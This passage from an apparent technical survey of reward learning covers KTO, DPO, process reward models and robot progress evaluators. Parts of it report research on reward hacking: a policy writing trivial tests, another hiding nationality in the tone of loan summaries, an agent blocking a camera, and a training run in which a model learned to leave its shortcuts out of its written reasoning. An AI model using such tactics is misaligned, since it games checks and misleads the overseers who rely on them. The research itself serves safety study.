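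Answering took only slightly longer, at 7.88 seconds per pair. With 500 pairs, the car slowed for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than with plain comparisons. It scored fewer points, but the drop was statistically significant only against plain comparisons that allowed ties. The researchers recommend plain comparisons for tasks like real racing and safety reasons for tasks like driving in a city centre.

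In a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, the person named the most serious problem in each pair. The researchers could then make the car more careful about one hazard by lowering the targets for the others. But when they lowered the target for collisions from 1 to 0.98, the car also hit slightly more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them.

In a test that changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, the car trained with safety reasons still kept almost entirely off the grass, while the cars trained on plain comparisons became much worse. Wrong answers about unsafe clips did far more damage, and every version failed once more than 15% of the answers about those clips were wrong.

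The study's main weakness is that one person gave nearly all the answers, including all the frame labels. A second person repeated the comparisons with safety reasons. The resulting car drove about as well and never touched the grass, which is reassuring, but only about that version. The significance tests use ten test drives per trained model, so they reflect differences between tracks but not between people or training runs.

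### Single labels for language models

Language-model developers often have labels for single answers rather than preferences between pairs, such as a user's thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, or a program's pass or fail on a test suite. DPO cannot use these labels directly because it needs a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a loss that needs only one answer and its label. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

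Like DPO, KTO measures how much more probable an answer y to a prompt x has become since training began:

r = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

It compares r with a reference point z₀, which is the average of r over the answers that the current model would give. The loss for one example is

λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] if the label is "approve"

λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] if the label is "reject"

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in DPO, β sets how quickly the loss levels off, and λ_D and λ_U are weights for approved and rejected answers. In words, training raises approved answers above the reference point and pushes rejected answers below it, with less and less benefit from going further.

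Suppose β is 0.5 and both weights are 1. At the start, r and z₀ are zero and the loss is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of an approved answer, r becomes 0.693 and the loss falls to 0.414. But if z₀ has also risen to 0.693, the loss is back at 0.5. Moving the model equally far from the reference model everywhere therefore doesn't reduce the loss, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the approved answers.

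Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow because the model would have to keep generating new answers. KTO instead estimates it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averaging r over these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduces a related method that sets the reference point by contrasting approved and rejected examples. According to *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), this reduces bias and makes training more stable.

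The weights matter when one label is much more common than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the approved examples have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the rejected examples. With one approved example for every ten rejected, if λ_U is 1, λ_D would be between 10 and 15. For a task such as preventing toxic answers, they suggest giving the rejected examples more total weight.

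Because the loss flattens at both ends, examples that are already very easy or very hard for the model have little effect on training. This protects against mislabelled data, since an approved answer that the model scores very low may have the wrong label. It can also prevent the model from learning from correct examples that are difficult. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and longer training to reduce that risk.

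The loss cannot correct for how the labels were collected. *Binary Classifier Optimization* warns that approved and rejected answers often come from different distributions, for instance when one model wrote most of the approved answers and another wrote most of the rejected ones. The trained model could then copy the first model's style instead of learning what people liked. Users may also click thumbs up on flattery, which training would reinforce.

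### When single labels match pairs

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO mostly on preference data, treating each preferred answer as approved and each rejected answer as disapproved. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one experiment, a model trained with KTO solved 53.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, and one trained with DPO solved 40.0%. With only one answer from each pair, which halved the data, the KTO model still solved 50.0%.

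With a different model and dataset, using one answer per prompt cut the training data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the reference answers 63.1% of the time, against 60.0% for DPO. The margin of error on each figure is almost 4 points, so the results are best treated as a tie, which is still a good result for single labels with so much less data. In another test, KTO still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the approved answers and gave the rest more weight.

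Later comparisons are less favourable to KTO. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained four sizes of one model family with the same code and data and tested them on the same kind of school mathematics:

| Model size (parameters) | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.8% | 34.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 51.2% | 49.1% |
| 3 billion | 15.3% | 14.4% |
| 7 billion | 80.2% | 83.9% |

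The scores at 3 billion parameters are low mainly because the models wrote their answers in the wrong format. The differences at the three smaller sizes are about as large as the variation between training runs, or smaller. DPO is ahead at 7 billion, but there is no usable estimate of the variation between runs at that size. Li also tested 19 alternatives to DPO's loss at 1.5 billion parameters, including KTO, and none was significantly better. Li estimates that the choice of loss changes the score by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 50 for model size.

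The most relevant evidence for agents comes from *Bathys*, in which Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer difficult questions by searching the web. They labelled whole trajectories as desirable or undesirable. The undesirable ones included wrong answers, timeouts, conclusions without evidence, and searches that continued long after the agent had found enough information. Training with KTO raised accuracy from 53.5% to 57.0% for a 9-billion-parameter model and from 65.0% to 66.5% for a 27-billion-parameter model. Training with DPO instead, on pairs from the same pool of trajectories, lowered accuracy to 49.5% and 63.5%, respectively.

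These results come from 200 questions, so the larger model's gain is three extra correct answers. Chen and colleagues say the results do not establish statistical significance. The pairing changed the data each method trained on as well as the loss. KTO also increased the share of searches that ran out of time, from 9.5% to 20% for the smaller model and from 15.5% to 26% for the larger one.

The results give little reason to convert single labels into pairs or pairs into single labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for data that already consists of single labels, especially if approvals and rejections are unbalanced. For pairs, they expect DPO to do better when the preferences are clean and consistent, and KTO to do better when people contradict one another.

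A single label for a long piece of work also doesn't identify which parts are right or wrong. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program with four functions, of which only the last contains a mistake. The program fails its tests, so KTO makes all four functions less likely, including the three correct ones. The paper's training data also included the opposite case, programs that passed overall although one of their functions failed its own tests.

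### Choosing between labels and comparisons

Labels work best when people agree on the threshold for success. In the driving study, agreement varied widely within one task. When at least one clip was unsafe, the two labellers contradicted each other in only about 2% of the pairs that both answered. When both clips were safe and the question was which car drove better, they contradicted each other in 23%. Whether a car is on the grass has a fairly clear answer, so a yes-or-no question suits it. Driving quality has no such threshold, and the three frame labels captured it poorly.

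People can also set the threshold in different places. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated a simulated robot's behaviour and differed greatly in how many rating classes they used and how often they used each. Each person's own ratings still trained a policy nearly as well as simulated ratings did, so different standards are mainly a problem when a project pools labels from several people. A strict judge and a lenient one may disagree about whether a shirt is folded well enough but agree on which of two shirts is neater.

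Tasks of unequal difficulty cause a similar problem. If every answer to a hard question gets a low score, a reward model can confuse the difficulty of the question with the quality of the answer. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proved that training on the difference between two scores for the same prompt removes this error, because whatever the scores share cancels out. But the differences can give noisier estimates than the scores themselves, so neither approach is always better. Training on differences is most useful when prompts vary in ways that the reward model cannot represent.

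*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes the usual argument for comparisons, that people find them easier, as an assumption. In the driving study, a comparison took more than four times as long as a label, but the extra time was worthwhile because each comparison improved the reward model more.

The information in a yes-or-no answer also depends on how often the agent succeeds. An answer carries one bit, the maximum, if half of the attempts succeed, about 0.08 bits on average if one in a hundred succeeds, and none if every attempt fails. Comparisons can still rank the failures, but Singh and colleagues point out that early attempts can all be equally bad.

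The success images in their method solve part of this problem because the classifier can learn to recognize the goal before the robot has ever reached it. A starting policy learned from demonstrations also helps. Labels become less useful again once nearly every attempt succeeds. A robot that always folds the shirt gets a yes every time, even if the sleeves are crooked. To improve it further, people have to compare its attempts or adopt a stricter definition of success.

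## Supervising steps and progress within a task

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and any wrong step ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the agent finishes correctly in 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% of attempts. A failed attempt contains 1.6 wrong steps on average, so a "no" at the end applies to about 48 correct steps as well as the one or two wrong ones. These figures vary between tasks because real agents can undo some mistakes, and one mistake often leads to another. In any case, an algorithm that learns only from the final label has to compare many attempts to find the faulty steps.

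An *outcome reward model* learns only from the results of whole attempts, while a *process reward model* scores each step and so can identify where an attempt went wrong. Much of the early work on these models used mathematics problems, where a written solution consists of separate steps that a trained reader can check individually.

### Step labels from people

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) illustrates step labelling with a problem that asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5, whose denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. A correct solution calls the numerator x, writes 5x = 2(3x − 7), expands this to 5x = 6x − 14 and gets x = 14. Suppose a model expands the bracket wrongly, writes 5x = 6x − 7 and answers 7. An outcome label records only that 7 is wrong. A person labelling steps would mark the expansion as the first mistake, and the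 last line follows correctly from it.

Six months earlier, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had compared the two kinds of supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a 70-billion-parameter language model on grade-school word problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, defined as a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. That step and all later ones were labeled incorrect, and the earlier ones correct. The researchers discarded about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too often or found the problem ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The outcome reward model needed no annotators because a program could compare final answers with the stored ones.

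Each trained system wrote 96 solutions per problem and chose one, either by majority vote or with a reward model. The researchers measured how often the chosen answer was wrong. They also had people look for faulty reasoning in the solutions that reached the right answer.

| How the policy learned | How the system chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
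| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then training on the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
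| Imitation, then training on the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone produced nearly as many correct answers as imitating human-written solutions, but the reasoning behind them was faulty much more often. Once the policy had imitated those solutions, the choice between the two reward models made almost no difference. The figures for reasoning errors are also rough, since the 3.4% rate could be anywhere from 0 to 6.8%, depending on whether one rater or both had to find a mistake.

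One explanation is that the outcome reward model had learned to recognise sound reasoning without being trained on step labels. Its scores agreed more closely with the annotators' step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their dataset. In short arithmetic problems, bad reasoning seldom leads to the right number, so an outcome label indicates fairly well whether the steps are sound.

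Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and a version of GPT-4. They collected 800,000 labels, about 80 times as many, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first mistake. Neutral covered steps that were valid but unhelpful, or subtly misleading. Without an answer key, labeling steps this way takes little more work than judging the whole solution, because annotators have to look for the first mistake either way.

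The resulting model gives each step a probability of being correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. A solution with ten steps at 0.99 each scores 0.90, but if one of those steps drops to 0.3, the solution scores 0.27. A long solution can score poorly even if every step is sound, since 50 steps at 0.98 each give a score of only 0.36.

The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing from up to 1,860 candidates per problem. It beat both the outcome reward model and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates each, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

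The two reward models had learned from different solutions, which could explain part of the gap. Lightman and colleagues therefore had the large process reward model label solutions for a series of smaller reward models. When trained on the same solutions, the smaller models did better with step labels than with outcome labels at every amount of data. Outcome labels did worse partly because the answer checker marked solutions as correct when they reached the right number by bad reasoning. When the large model judged whole solutions instead, the outcome reward models improved but still did worse than the models trained on step labels.

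The two studies are compatible, because Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. Another difference is that Uesato and colleagues trained policies, whereas Lightman and colleagues only chose among finished solutions and left reinforcement learning for later work. The second result shows that step labels can produce a better model for scoring solutions, but not that a policy trained on those scores would improve by as much.

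### Step labels from repeated continuations

Labelling 800,000 steps by hand is beyond most projects. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), two systems from 2024, Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, extended process reward models to much more data by replacing human annotators with repeated attempts at the task. The software returns the agent to the situation just before a step, lets the policy finish the task several times, and counts the successes. It then does the same from just after the step. If 6 of 8 attempts succeed from before the step and 2 of 8 succeed from after it, the estimated chance of success has dropped from 75% to 25%, and the step is suspect.

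Eight continuations give only a rough estimate. If the true chance of success is 50% both before and after a step, two sets of eight will still show a drop this large about 4% of the time. That means about two false alarms in a 50-step attempt where the chance of success never changes. More continuations would reduce the false alarms, but running even eight from each of the 50 positions takes as many steps as about 200 complete attempts. If the chance of success drops once and stays low, the software can find the drop in about six checks by testing the middle of the attempt first and then repeatedly halving the part left to search.

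The software also has to return to the middle of an attempt. This is easy with a mathematics solution and possible in a simulator that can save its state. For a coding agent, the software needs a copy of the agent's files and running programs at each step. With a physical robot, someone would have to put every object back in place eight times per step.

A continuation label measures the current policy's chance of success after a step, which is different from whether the step is correct. A mistake gets a good label if the policy usually corrects it later, and a sound step can get a bad label if it leads to a situation that the policy handles poorly. The labels also go out of date as the policy improves.

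The outcome reward model of Uesato and colleagues produces a similar estimate without extra attempts. It learns to predict, after every step, whether the final answer will be right, so a drop in the predicted chance of success marks a suspect step. *BioPRM* (2026), which trains a model to check laboratory protocols, notes that developers can also derive step rewards from outcome labels alone if they give the reward model a particular mathematical form.

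### Rubrics and step judges for language-model agents

A line of algebra is right or wrong, but an agent's decision to open a file or run a search is harder to classify. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the correctness of a single agent action is not clear-cut, so researchers estimate it from the eventual outcome. The alternative is a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that a person or a model applies to each step.

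*VersaPRM* (2025), a process reward model for several subjects, uses a rubric that grades steps as good, OK or bad. A good step is accurate, fits what came before, takes a sensible direction, and is easy to check with common knowledge or a simple calculation. An OK step is correct but redundant, or makes only a little progress. A reasonable idea that turns out to be a dead end can still count as good under this rubric, but it would get a worse continuation label because it lowered the chance of success. If the aim is sensible exploration rather than results alone, the rubric is a better fit than continuation labels.

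The rubric also requires the grader to mark a step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort. This should encourage work that people can follow, but it also penalises correct steps that are hard to verify.

The criteria for judging a step have to change with the task. *PRO-Step* trains agents that answer questions by looking up documents, and its judge checks both whether a step's reasoning is valid and whether the retrieved passages support it, since valid reasoning can still rest on a fact that appears in none of them. The judge writes out its reasons before giving a grade, and those reasons also identify the error. The system uses the grades to search through possible next steps, then trains the policy on pairs of better and worse steps from that search. *BioPRM* gives a judgment for every annotated step, a type of error, and a separate judgment of the whole protocol.

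Some step checks don't need a learned judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* builds agents' programs from operations that each declare what kind of input they accept and what kind of output they return. Ordinary code can then check every step against its declaration, without labels or predictions. This catches a search that returns text where the next operation needs a date, but it can't catch a wrong date in the right format.

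Learned step judges have been less dependable than the mathematics results suggest. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites tests from 2024 in which existing process reward models typically failed on problems harder than those in the two standard sets they had trained on. General language models prompted to criticise each step did better than these reward models. *VeriGate* (2026) accepts that process reward models help with credit assignment but warns against using them as the main reward, because a policy can learn to exploit their systematic errors. A step judge also gives the policy more scores to exploit, since a 50-step attempt receives 50 scores instead of a single verdict.

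### When the final verdict is enough

Training on outcomes alone often works despite these difficulties in assigning credit. In experiments by Uesato and colleagues, it produced right answers nearly as often as imitating human solutions did, with less labelling. A policy that started from five worked examples and then trained on an outcome reward model got 13.8% of answers wrong, about one percentage point more than the best system. Its rate of faulty reasoning, 5.5%, was also close to the best.

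Suppose that at one of the 50 steps in the opening example, the agent takes a particular wrong action in 2% of attempts. Among 1,000 attempts, about 20 contain this mistake and all of them fail, whereas 37% of the others succeed. If the action were harmless, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be about 1 in 10,000, so the mistake is clear from the outcomes. Among 100 attempts, only about two contain the mistake, which is too few to identify it, because two attempts without it would both fail about 40% of the time. A step label could have marked the action as wrong the first time the agent took it.

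Outcome labels are therefore a good choice when attempts are easy to repeat and some of them succeed. A language model can try a mathematics problem thousands of times, while a robot folding boxes can make far fewer attempts. But even on physical robots, Amin and colleagues used yes-or-no labels from the end of each attempt to train a network that estimates the time remaining, which gave them useful signals about the middle of an attempt.

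*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* gives another argument against using learned step judges. Answer checkers and unit tests became popular partly because they are harder to exploit than a learned reward model, and a process reward model reintroduces that weakness. The case for step supervision is strongest when successes are rare, when attempts take a lot of resources, or when the steps themselves matter. For example, a tutor that gives the right answer with a wrong explanation has failed at its job, but an outcome label would mark the attempt as a success.

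### Approval from an overseer who looks ahead

Any fault in the final check carries over to continuation labels. Suppose a coding agent deletes the tests that its program fails, and the checker doesn't detect this. The number of continuations that pass might jump from 2 of 8 to 8 of 8, so the deletion would get the best label of any step in the attempt, even though a person reading the step would reject it.

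Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method on this difference. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards

whereas MONA favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + overseer's approval

Approval is an estimate by the overseer, the person or model that judges the agent, of how much an action will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful. If an action sets up a later trick, the trick's success does not reinforce the action, because later rewards don't count toward earlier actions.

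MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, where an agent gets an undeserved reward only by combining two or more steps. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three small settings, giving MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same step rewards in each.

In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the test cases for correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same expected output, and code that passed them without solving the problem. It received a high measured reward but scored low on hidden, high-quality tests. The MONA policy received a lower measured reward but scored higher on the hidden tests.

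In the second, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary policy hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, because it had learned to hide that information in its tone. Its summary for a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 was favourable, while its summary for an otherwise identical English applicant stressed how little money was left over. Changing only the nationality changed the ordinary policy's decisions but not those of the MONA policy, which scored about as well as possible without that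 information.

The third setting was a simple grid where an agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in, but the agent could obstruct the camera's view and push in a second block. If the intended route takes 10 steps, it earns 0.9 points, while a hack that takes 40 steps earns 1.6. Agents that optimised over enough future steps learned to obstruct the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

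In the loan setting, the researchers also tried basing approval on outcomes. They had a fixed copy of a model complete the decision after each summary and used the result as the approval score. The hidden signals came back because the policy learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the fixed model. Continuation labels work similarly, and Farquhar and colleagues explicitly rule out several automatic labelling methods for this reason. Such labels can still help with credit assignment, but they don't protect against a faulty final check.

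MONA has no effect on hacks that fit into a single step. A policy could still flatter a user in one reply or, in the programming setting, write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. The overseer has to catch such hacks directly, so Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

MONA performs worse when the overseer fails to recognise good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder. An overseer would have been unlikely to approve the move in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. A compromise is to count the rewards of the next few steps in training and use approval for everything after that. In the grid, counting more steps generally improved performance but also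 made the hack more likely. The approval scores didn't have to be very accurate, because even with a lot of noise added to them, some number of steps gave good performance without hacking.

These experiments give clear evidence about how the method works but little about its drawbacks in practice. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers designed each setting to contain a reward hack. In January 2025, they advised developers to rely on better monitoring for the systems of the time and to consider MONA where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable.

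### Progress scores for robots

The corresponding models for robots usually estimate progress from video, because a robot's movements don't divide into steps as neatly as an algebra solution does. A progress score can be used to choose the best of several attempts or as a reward throughout training. A score used as a reward has to fall when the robot undoes its own work.

Liang and colleagues tested whether current models can do this by running 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The videos cover 52 tasks and five types of robot. All the robots ran learned policies, so the failures arose naturally. Nineteen of the evaluators were specialised robot reward models, seven were general models that accept images, and one was built to choose among fixed answers.

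Annotators first listed what each instruction required, including the right objects, destinations and order, and noted whether each item could later lose its credit. An object that must stay in place loses its credit if the robot knocks it away, while a required action such as pressing a button stays credited. The annotators then marked every success, loss and retry frame by frame. In more than half of the recorded attempts, at least one item lost its credit.

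The best evaluators ranked whole attempts well enough to choose which recordings to train on. Three of them gave the highest final score to the most complete attempt in at least three-quarters of cases, compared with fewer than half for a random choice. When Liang and colleagues kept only the top tenth of attempts, as ranked by any of three strong evaluators, the share that fully succeeded was about twice that in a random selection. Other evaluators were much worse, and one picked the most complete attempt less often than chance.

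No evaluator reliably lowered its score when progress fell. Liang and colleagues checked whether the evaluator's score moved in the same direction as true progress in each one-second interval where true progress changed. All the evaluators in the table are specialised except GPT-6.1 Sol, which is a general model.

| Evaluator | Share of real losses it reported | Share of reported losses that were real |
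|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, comparing two images | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, viewing images in sequence | 24% | 74% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (4 billion parameters), several cameras | 57% | 22% |
| VLAC-Cut | 27% | 28% |
| RoboReward (4 billion parameters) | 4% | 21% |

RoboReward was among the best at selecting successful attempts, but it missed nearly every loss. A good result on finished attempts is therefore weak evidence that a score can guide training from moment to moment. The way a model is asked also matters, as GPT-6.1 Sol reported more losses when it compared two images, but most of those reports were wrong.

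Evaluators were better at recognising a dropped object than one in the wrong place. A drop looks like a setback, but a model has to check the instruction to see that a carefully placed object is in the wrong place. In one video, a robot returning books knocked over the whole shelf. Of the nine evaluators that Liang and colleagues plotted, five lowered their scores after the shelf fell and two raised theirs.

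Much of this comes from the training data. Most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, and an easy way to label them is to treat the halfway point in time as 50% progress. A model trained this way can learn to score later frames higher whatever they show. Developers often check whether the model's scores rise during successful demonstrations, but a model that only tracked elapsed time would also pass that test. Some projects add videos played backwards to teach the model that progress can be lost, although a real falling object doesn't look like a video of someone placing it played in reverse.

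An evaluator that misses lost progress can cause serious problems when its score becomes a reward. Suppose a robot earns 0.25 for putting a book on a shelf, and the evaluator doesn't detect when the book falls off. If the system adds up its scores for separate movements, the robot can earn another 0.25 each time it puts the same book back. The pacing agent's reward had the same flaw, because it gave a bonus for each step forward and no penalty for stepping back.

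A camera view can also lack the evidence an evaluator needs to judge the task. More than a third of the single-camera views in the benchmark showed only part of that evidence or none of it. Hiding the decisive evidence made nearly every evaluator less accurate, and none of the 27 had an output for cases where the evidence was insufficient. Most of the evaluators that compared two images still reported progress when the view contained no evidence about the task. Liang and colleagues mention one model they did not test, ProgressLM, that can respond that a question is unanswerable.

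In this test, all five evaluators that accept each camera's images separately did better with a poor main view plus two other views than with a good main view alone. One evaluator that received the same views tiled into a single picture did not improve. A project with a fixed budget may therefore gain more from a second camera than from a larger reward model, provided the model has a separate input for that camera.

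### Judging actions and judging stated reasoning

Language-model agents usually write out their reasoning before they act, so a supervisor can judge the reasoning as well as the actions. If an agent writes that it will make the tests pass by copying the expected outputs, penalising that sentence might seem a quick way to stop the cheating.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that in one training run Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts also apply to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start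 of the run to 36.4% by the end.

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. If the 26% accurately measures the increase in shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the judge could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and not part of any released model, and a comparison between two runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

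The result makes sense because the agent can avoid the two penalties in different ways. If a checker penalises copying expected outputs, the agent has to stop copying them or hide the copying in the code. If the penalty depends on the reasoning, the agent can keep copying, and keep whatever reward that earns, by leaving the copying out of its reasoning. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

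This advice is consistent with using process reward models for mathematics, which judge written reasoning, because in those experiments the written solution was the work itself. A reader can see when a step is missing, and the labels reward sound steps instead of punishing the model for admitting something. An agent, however, can omit its real plan from its private reasoning before a command without making the result incomplete. Step-level supervision of agents is therefore safer when it applies to commands, edits and their effects, which the environment can record independently.

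Leaving the reasoning unpenalised removes one incentive for a model to conceal its plans, but others can remain. In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model earned extra reward for mentioning nationality. It still didn't mention nationality, and still hid it in the tone of its summaries. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, and that the reward for accurate loan decisions was enough to encourage the hidden signal.

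## Getting more from each hour of human judgment

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) assumed that a person makes 750 comparisons an hour and estimated that these yield only a few hundred bits. A demonstration of an Atari game records 15 actions every second. Researchers therefore try to get more information from each hour of a person's time. They can show the agent roughly what to do before asking for comparisons, choose the questions more carefully, let the agent learn from unlabelled experience, or have a model give some of the answers.

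### Starting from demonstrations

Comparisons teach an agent very little while it can't reach anything worth comparing. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, points are rare, so most pairs of early clips show two agents scoring nothing. Ibarz and colleagues tested whether demonstrations solve this problem on nine Atari games, again hiding the score from the agent. Their procedure adds an imitation stage to the 2017 one:

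1. An expert game tester plays each game between three and nine times.
2. The policy learns to imitate the recordings.
3. The software runs this policy and cuts pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, from the results.
4. An annotator compares 500 pairs, and the reward model trains on the answers.
5. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the reward model.
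6. The policy practises for 50 million steps. Every 100,000 steps, the software picks new pairs for the annotator, and the reward model trains further.

The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, and the labelling rate fell to half its initial value after 5 million steps. The researchers also tried schedules of 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 comparisons. In most runs, a program labelled the comparisons using the game's true score. Contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning labelled them in separate runs.

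Without demonstrations, the agent made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, however many comparisons it received. On Hero, extra comparisons helped only when the agent also had demonstrations. On Qbert, demonstrations and 1,133 comparisons produced a better player than 6,800 comparisons alone. One demonstration was typically enough for a significant improvement, and half of the demonstrations worked about as well as all of them.

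Ibarz and colleagues report that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Labeling the full schedule of comparisons takes about nine hours at 750 an hour, while recording the demonstrations took between 12 and 84 minutes per game. They estimated the saving mainly from simulated labels, so the estimate leaves out most of the mistakes and odd preferences of real annotators.

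In seven of the nine games, the agent with only about 1,000 comparisons also beat a policy trained purely on the demonstrations. The table gives average scores for agents that had demonstrations plus either the full schedule of simulated comparisons or the true score.

| Game | Expert | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
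| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agent beat the expert's average score on three games, all of which the expert played rather badly. On Montezuma's Revenge, where comparisons alone achieved nothing, it made real progress but still scored less than a tenth of what the expert did.

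The agents in the table also trained on extra labels that needed no annotator. The software paired each clip from the first batch with a random clip from the demonstrations and recorded the demonstration as the better one, which added 1,000 labelled pairs to the 500 the simulated annotator had judged. This helped on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. On Private Eye, adding comparisons without these extra labels made the agent much worse than imitation alone. The extra labels can hurt performance if the expert isn't very good. In Breakout, the best strategy is to tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball around behind it, which the expert never did, and the extra labels lowered the score. In Enduro, the demonstrations themselves limited the agent's performance, because training kept pulling the policy towards the expert's choices.

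Demonstrations also have to look exactly like the agent's own experience. The researchers had blanked out the score in both the recordings and the live game, but the blanked-out areas were slightly misaligned. This cut the agent's results to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

### When annotators try to steer

Human labels did better than simulated ones only on BeamRider. They did about as well on most games and clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Random errors explain part of the worse results. The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, but in simulated tests that much noise seriously hurt performance only in Montezuma's Revenge.

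The larger problem was that annotators tried to help the agent. Ibarz and colleagues had told them to judge only the outcomes visible in the clips, but the labels show that the annotator preferred clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, presumably to encourage it. Instead, the agent fell into what the paper calls "reward pits", where it repeated the same fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, dying doesn't lower the game's score, but the annotator also marked down clips in which the character died, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could then gain by dropping the ball on purpose, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

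Engineers make the same mistakes when they write shaping bonuses by hand, but the mistakes are harder to spot in thousands of separate answers than in a line of code. Demonstrations are a safer way to show an agent where to explore, and they let annotators judge only results.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

An agent produces far more pairs of clips than people can judge, and judging many of them would not improve the reward model. The 2017 system chose pairs by *ensemble disagreement*, favouring those on which its three networks' predictions differed most.

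Suppose a robot is learning how to carry coffee, and each network predicts the chance that a person will prefer the first of two paths:

| Pair | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
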